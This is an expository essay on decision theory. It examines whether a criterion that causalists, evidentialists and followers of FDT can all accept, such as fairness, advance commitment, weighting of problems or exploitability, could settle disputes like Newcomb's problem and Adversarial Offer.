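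Chris Leong asks in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a Fair Problem* whether the problem is fair. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that Newcomb's problem is fair because the forecast depends only on the agent's decision. But in Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor can reliably forecast only agents whose algorithms are simple enough, so how an agent decides seems to matter too. Two agents with the same policy could get different amounts if the predictor could reliably forecast only one of them, and the problem would then fail the policy-based test.

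Someone in the discussion replies by imagining a long series of these games, in which the predictor learns from the agents' earlier choices. The predictor will eventually learn what each agent does, however complicated her algorithm is. Her payoff will then depend only on her policy, and the problem will be fair. The two answers are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how the predictor makes his forecast.

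Another participant doubts that defining a class of fair problems is useful, but gives a bargaining game to show why the case matters anyway. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. One player is human, and the other is a machine that predicts her perfectly. She reasons that if she writes 9, the machine will predict this and write 1. She writes 9 and gets $9, while the machine gets $1 despite being the better predictor.

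Leong thinks that being harmed by one's own predictive power is just part of dealing with other agents, and that an unfair problem can still be worth studying. The other participant would rather look for the theory that makes the best trade-offs across the problems agents can expect to face. By that standard, losing the bargaining game counts against a theory whether or not the game is fair.

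## Whether a criterion acceptable to all sides exists

Someone who judges theories by the problems agents can expect to face doesn't have to decide which problems are fair. Several other proposals try to compare the theories without a definition of fairness that favours one of them. Such a proposal helps only if its criterion is theory-neutral, meaning that followers of CDT, EDT and FDT can all accept it before they settle which theory is right.

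### Three demands

A criterion can't be neutral between decision theories if it mentions a dependence relation they disagree about. If it allows only what an agent's acts *cause* to affect her score, for example, the evidentialist has lost before any payoffs are compared.

A criterion acceptable to all sides can't settle Newcomb's problem by itself. "The right theory is the one whose followers leave Newcomb's problem with the most money" doesn't refer to any relation of dependence, but a two-boxer could accept it only by giving up her view. An acceptable criterion may still count against two-boxing indirectly, for example by exposing a fault in causal decision theory, in some other case, that causalists would also recognize.

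Finally, the criterion has to allow some problems in which the theories recommend different acts. We could call a problem fair only if all three theories recommend the same act in it. Nobody would have much reason to object, but the theories would tie on every fair problem.

The criteria discussed so far don't meet these demands. Wells's equal opportunity condition and Gallow's measure of created wealth both need an account of what the agent can't control. Policy-based fairness and prior expected value don't mention control, but to apply them to Newcomb's problem, we have to decide whether the forecast stays fixed while the agent's policy varies.

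### Choosing in advance

All sides agree that an agent who knows she will face Newcomb's problem should make herself a one-boxer if she can do so before the predictor examines her. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, one-boxers average $799,000 more than two-boxers, so even a follower of CDT would pay up to that much to become a one-boxer.

The theories agree here because the choice of dependence relation makes no difference. What the agent does on Monday causes the forecast, is evidence about it, and determines the decision function that the predictor will model. This suggests a criterion on which the best theory is the one an agent would choose to follow before anyone makes predictions about her.

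Schwarz accepts that everyone agrees about Monday's choice, but he points out that this choice isn't part of Newcomb's problem. There the agent chooses on Wednesday, after the predictor has filled the box or left it empty. To get from Monday's choice to Wednesday's, we need the further premise that it is rational to do later whatever it was best to commit to earlier. If we add this premise, the criterion settles Newcomb's problem, and a causalist will reject it. Without the premise, the criterion doesn't distinguish the theories, because they all recommend the same choice on Monday.

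Oesterheld and Conitzer criticize CDT in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), but they don't think it is a fault that CDT's advice changes between Monday and Wednesday. A causalist can explain the change by pointing to the moment when she loses causal control over the box. They add that it would be hypocritical for an evidentialist to complain, since EDT's advice also changes. Before she sees the contents of two transparent boxes, EDT recommends that she commit herself to leaving the $1,000, and pay to do so if necessary. After she sees them, it recommends taking both boxes.

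We could try to remove the inconsistency by revising CDT so that agents always do what they would earlier have committed to. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that this makes the answer depend on trivial facts about when the problem starts. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On one reading of the revised theory, she follows the policy she would have committed to before her first decision. Because the peppermint decision came before the prediction, she takes one box on Saturday. Without the peppermint, her first decision would have come after the prediction, and she would have taken both boxes.

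The timing of the advance choice also matters. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) imagine an artificial agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Someone who writes the agent's code before it is copied should make it cooperate, because both players will have the same code. Someone who can edit only one player after the copying should make that player defect, because the other will stay as it is. Soares and Fallenstein agree with CDT's advice about the late edit, but they think a player that simply finds itself in the game should cooperate.

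A follower of CDT who could choose her future decision procedure would therefore choose something close to FDT, but not FDT itself. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, describes the procedure she would choose. It takes account of other people's predictions only if they draw on what they learn about her after she adopts it. If she adopts it on Monday, it differs from FDT in this way:

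| When the predictor studied her | Follower of FDT | Follower of the procedure CDT would choose on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| After Monday | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Before Monday, correctly working out what she would become and do | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |

The date on which she happens to choose therefore affects everything she does later. According to Arbital, any other agents she goes on to build will treat the same date as special.

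It would be odd if this procedure were the correct theory of rational choice, since two agents in the same situation might have to act differently because one chose her procedure a week earlier. The test also doesn't exclude rigged rewards. If the agent expects someone to give a fortune to people who choose by alphabetical order, she should adopt alphabetical decision theory. We could exclude such rewards by considering only fair problems, but then we would again need a definition of fairness.

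### Weighing every problem

One idea discussed earlier is to count every problem, fair or unfair, and let the unfair ones cancel. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* applies this idea to five problems, all with perfect predictors. One of them, Newcomb's Apology, is like Newcomb's Revenge, except that the million goes to people who would take *one* box in the ordinary problem. In both, the simulated agent wrongly believes she is facing the ordinary problem.

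| Problem | Follower of FDT | Follower of CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| A prize for following CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| A prize for following FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If we write w for the weight of a problem, FDT's lead over CDT is the sum of three amounts:

- $999,000 × w(Newcomb's problem)
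- $1,000,000 × [w(Apology) − w(Revenge)]
- $1,000,000 × [w(prize for FDT) − w(prize for CDT)]

The post argues that Revenge and Apology are symmetrical, and so are the two prizes. If the two members of each pair have equal weight, both bracketed terms are zero and only FDT's lead in Newcomb's problem remains.

The argument depends on the weights being equal. Someone who lives among people hostile to FDT might give Newcomb's problem a weight of 0.1, Revenge and Apology 0.25 each, the prize for CDT 0.3 and the prize for FDT 0.1. FDT then leads by $99,900 on Newcomb's problem but trails by $200,000 on the two prizes, so CDT is ahead by $100,100 overall.

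The post partly anticipates this by comparing the set of all problems to the setting of a "no free lunch" theorem, in which no method does better than every other across all possible cases. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, argues that for any decision theory, we can construct a problem in which followers of some other theory do better, even if nobody rewards or punishes them for the theory they follow. The post answers that we need a prior, an initial view of how likely the various problems are. That seems right, but people with different priors can rank the theories differently.

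Equal weights also don't help until we know which problems form a pair. We can construct a more direct mirror image of Newcomb's problem by having the predictor put the million in box B only if he forecasts that the agent will take *both* boxes in this very problem. Followers of all three theories will then take both. With a perfect predictor, the totals are:

| | Newcomb's problem | Its mirror image | Total |
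|---|---|---|---|
| Follower of FDT | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $2,001,000 |
| Follower of CDT | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,002,000 |
| Someone who always takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Adding a problem that rewards two-boxing is a good answer to the suspicion that FDT does well only because Newcomb's problem rewards one-boxing. Someone who always takes one box then falls slightly behind the follower of CDT, but the follower of FDT stays far ahead because she changes her choice to suit the predictor's rule. A follower of EDT does the same and gets the same total.

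A causalist will reply that the mirror image adds $1,001,000 to each theory's total, so the whole $999,000 gap still comes from Newcomb's problem. If she had no opportunity to get the million there, a second problem in which everyone does equally well doesn't give her one.

She can also propose a different pair. If Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's Revenge have equal weights, a follower of FDT gets $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $1,001,000, and a follower of CDT gets $1,000 + $1,001,000 = $1,002,000, so CDT is ahead by $1,000. Schwarz thinks these two problems are completely analogous, so he could say they are the natural pair. A defender of FDT can object that the payoffs in Revenge depend on behaviour in some other problem, and that it should be paired with Apology instead. But to decide which pairing is right, we have to know which differences between problems matter, and a definition of fairness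 was supposed to tell us that.

Wei Dai suggests using the problems agents can expect to face, which would let evidence about the world determine the weights. This criterion wouldn't mention a disputed relation of dependence, but it wouldn't settle Newcomb's problem, since hardly anyone will ever face it. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention that even someone who thinks one-boxing is rational might stay with CDT because she can expect to lose almost nothing by it in the real world.

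However, which problems an agent meets may depend on the theory she follows. Suppose the blackmailer in Yudkowsky and Soares's case, who demands $1,000 and threatens a loss of $1,000,000, approaches everyone who would pay and, by mistake, one in 10,000 of those who wouldn't. People who would pay lose $1,000 each, while people who would refuse lose an average of $1,000,000 / 10,000 = $100. But if we compare only people who received a demand, those who refuse lose $1,000,000 and those who pay lose $1,000. A causalist who prefers the second comparison can say that she is also using problems people really meet.

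All sides might agree on which comparison to use for a practical purpose. An engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime has reason to count the blackmail it will avoid as well as the blackmail it will face, and Schwarz grants that this is sensible. But she would learn from the comparison only which procedure to build, not which acts are rational.

### Exploitability

Oesterheld and Conitzer instead ask whether an agent who follows the theory would *voluntarily* lose money to someone else, meaning that she could have walked away without losing anything. They don't expect a good theory to earn the most money in every problem, since someone can always reward the followers of another theory. They think voluntary losses are also more troubling in practice, because other people can profit from arranging them. Newcomb's problem doesn't involve such a loss, because a causalist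 who expects to find box B empty won't pay more than $1,000 to play.

In their first example, Adversarial Offer, a seller has two boxes, B1 and B2, and a buyer may buy one of them for $1 or buy nothing. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. She predicts correctly 75 percent of the time, and the buyer cannot choose at random.

| The seller's prediction | Money in B1 | Money in B2 |
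|---|---|---|
| He will buy B1 | $0 | $3 |
| He will buy B2 | $3 | $0 |
| He will buy nothing | $3 | $3 |

Whichever box he buys contains the $3 only if she was wrong about him, which happens a quarter of the time. He therefore loses an average of 25 cents to the seller (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). Followers of EDT and FDT don't buy a box, so they lose no money.

A follower of CDT reasons that his choice can't affect the boxes. At least one of them certainly contains money, so the probabilities he gives to finding money in B1 and in B2 must add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least one half. Buying that box has an expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it. He will then realize that the box is probably empty and worth less than the $1 he paid.

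The usual defence of two-boxing, that one-boxers had better opportunities, doesn't work well here. People who don't buy usually have two full boxes in front of them, but they get nothing from either box and would leave with the same amount if both were empty. Their better opportunities therefore can't explain why they do better than people who buy.

One causalist reply is that the buyer may be unpredictable. But the seller needs to do only a little better than chance. If she is right about which box he buys 55 percent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. By his own reasoning, he can still expect to gain at least 0.5 × $2.10 − $1 = $0.05, but his average result is 0.45 × $2.10 − $1 = −$0.055. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61 percent more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2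 million rounds.

If the buyer had a coin whose toss the seller couldn't predict, he would profit by tossing it to choose a box. But under CDT he never strictly prefers tossing a coin to buying the box that seems better. The seller could also watch him and empty both boxes if he tosses the coin. Following CDT, he would then avoid tossing it, and she could exploit him as before.

A causalist might also say that her theory isn't meant for such strange situations, so poor results in them don't count against it. This defense is hard to accept from someone who relies on CDT's verdict in Newcomb's problem, which is just as strange.

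In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that CDT, properly understood, requires anyone to buy a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the buyer uses the probabilities he had before he started to deliberate. On the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, an option must have the highest expected utility by the probabilities the buyer has *as he chooses it*. If he is about to buy either box, he thinks that box is probably empty, so the other looks better. Buying nothing isn't stable either, because each box is then at least 75 percent likely to be full, which makes it worth at least $2.25.

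Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer has an even chance of picking a full box and gains 50 cents on average, so he does better than followers of EDT. If she can foresee it, no choice or state of indecision is stable. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is still intuitively better than buying a box, though he could understand someone who said that rationality doesn't determine what to do here.

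This keeps CDT from recommending the purchase, but it doesn't quite explain why the buyer should decline, because as soon as he decides not to buy, CDT implies that both boxes are bargains. Schwarz has to either rely on intuition here or add something to the theory.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest one possible addition. The buyer might have several sets of probabilities for what is in the boxes rather than one, including a set on which B1 is probably empty and a set on which B2 is, and judge each purchase by the set that makes it look worst. He would then buy nothing, but he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that gets him $1,000 more whatever the probabilities are.

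This shows that exploitability doesn't settle Newcomb's problem by itself. A causalist could admit that being exploited is a fault, change her theory to avoid it, and remain a two-boxer. The test is the best candidate so far, and it distinguishes between some theories, since it counts against the version of CDT that buys a box.

It still isn't entirely neutral. The buyer loses money only "in expectation", and causalists and evidentialists disagree about what an expectation is, so Oesterheld and Conitzer add a version in which he is certain to lose. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't commit to buying nothing on Tuesday, and he expects to buy a box and lose an average of 25 cents. If he follows CDT, he pays the 20 cents, although he would have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

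A causalist can't defend this the way she defends the change in her advice about Newcomb's problem, because the seller has already made her prediction by Monday, so the buyer doesn't lose control over anything between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer might say that his Monday self and his Tuesday self are different agents, and that neither is responsible for the pair of choices. Schwarz thinks it is fine for the buyer to pay on Monday if he knows he is inclined to do something stupid on Tuesday. In Schwarz's view, the mistake is the purchase, which his version of CDT doesn't recommend.

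The word "voluntarily" is also hard to apply in other cases. A follower of EDT who receives the termite letter pays $1,000 that she could have kept. But she won't agree that she could have refused without losing anything, because everyone who refuses after getting the letter has termites. Whether her loss counts as voluntary therefore depends on whether we accept her relation of dependence. A follower of FDT returns $9 to Alice on Friday although he could keep it. He has voluntarily lost $9 counting from Friday, but he has gained $11 counting from Monday, when she gave him $20. Adversarial Offer avoids both difficulties, because everyone agrees that a person who buys nothing gets nothing, and there is no earlier gift to count.

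### Arguing without a neutral criterion

If no criterion meets the three demands in every case, the parties can't settle their dispute just by comparing results. Schwarz thinks they can't, and he includes his own side in this. In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) reach a similar conclusion about rationality in general. They criticize the idea that we can choose between CDT, EDT and theories like FDT by picking the one that wins. They distinguish four things "winning" might mean and argue that none offers much guidance.

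One criterion could be never to follow a plan when one is certain that another is better. Nearly everyone would accept this rule, and it seems to count against paying the 20 cents on Monday. But many different ways of making decisions obey it. Clifton and DiGiovanni point out that the usual arguments of this kind show only that a person should act *as if* she had some set of probabilities and values, not which ones she should have or how she should reach her decisions.

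Winning could also mean doing well in the long run, by trying various strategies and keeping those that have worked best. Clifton and DiGiovanni object that we don't always get many attempts, and that we often can't observe the results we care about most. They have in mind decisions about advanced AI, where a mistake might be permanent.

A third meaning is having worked well in the past. Past success is a reason to trust a method only if whatever made it work before is still present. We wouldn't expect someone's good instincts about people to help her predict the stock market. Someone who relies on past successes therefore has to say which past cases resemble the present one. Causalists and their opponents disagree about this when they argue over whether rich one-boxers faced the same problem as poor two-boxers.

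Finally, people sometimes judge a theory by their intuitions rather than its results, saying that it wins when it recommends what already seems right to them, such as refusing a blackmailer. Anyone who rejects FDT because it recommends taking the box with the bomb is also judging it by intuition.

Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that we also need principles that we accept for reasons other than their results. Their examples include Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses, and the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when we have no reason to favour one of them. The cancelling argument needs something like the principle of indifference to justify its equal weights, so even an argument that FDT wins relies on a principle that can't be justified by appeal to winning.

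This doesn't show that the choice between the theories is arbitrary. In his referee report, Schwarz mentions arguments from representation theorems, which don't compare anyone's winnings. A representation theorem starts from simple rules about preferences, such as that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, and derives that a rational agent maximizes expected utility. Joyce proved such a theorem for CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that they can easily adapt it to FDT, but Schwarz doubts this, because the theorem requires an agent's probabilities to remain consistent when she supposes that she acts differently. Under FDT, she has to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have, which he thinks would make her probabilities inconsistent.

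Schwarz wants to know which of CDT's rules about preferences a follower of FDT rejects. An answer wouldn't end the dispute, since each side could still defend its own rules. But the two sides would then argue about those rules directly, by considering which they find most compelling. Clifton and DiGiovanni think we should argue about basic principles in ethics the same way.
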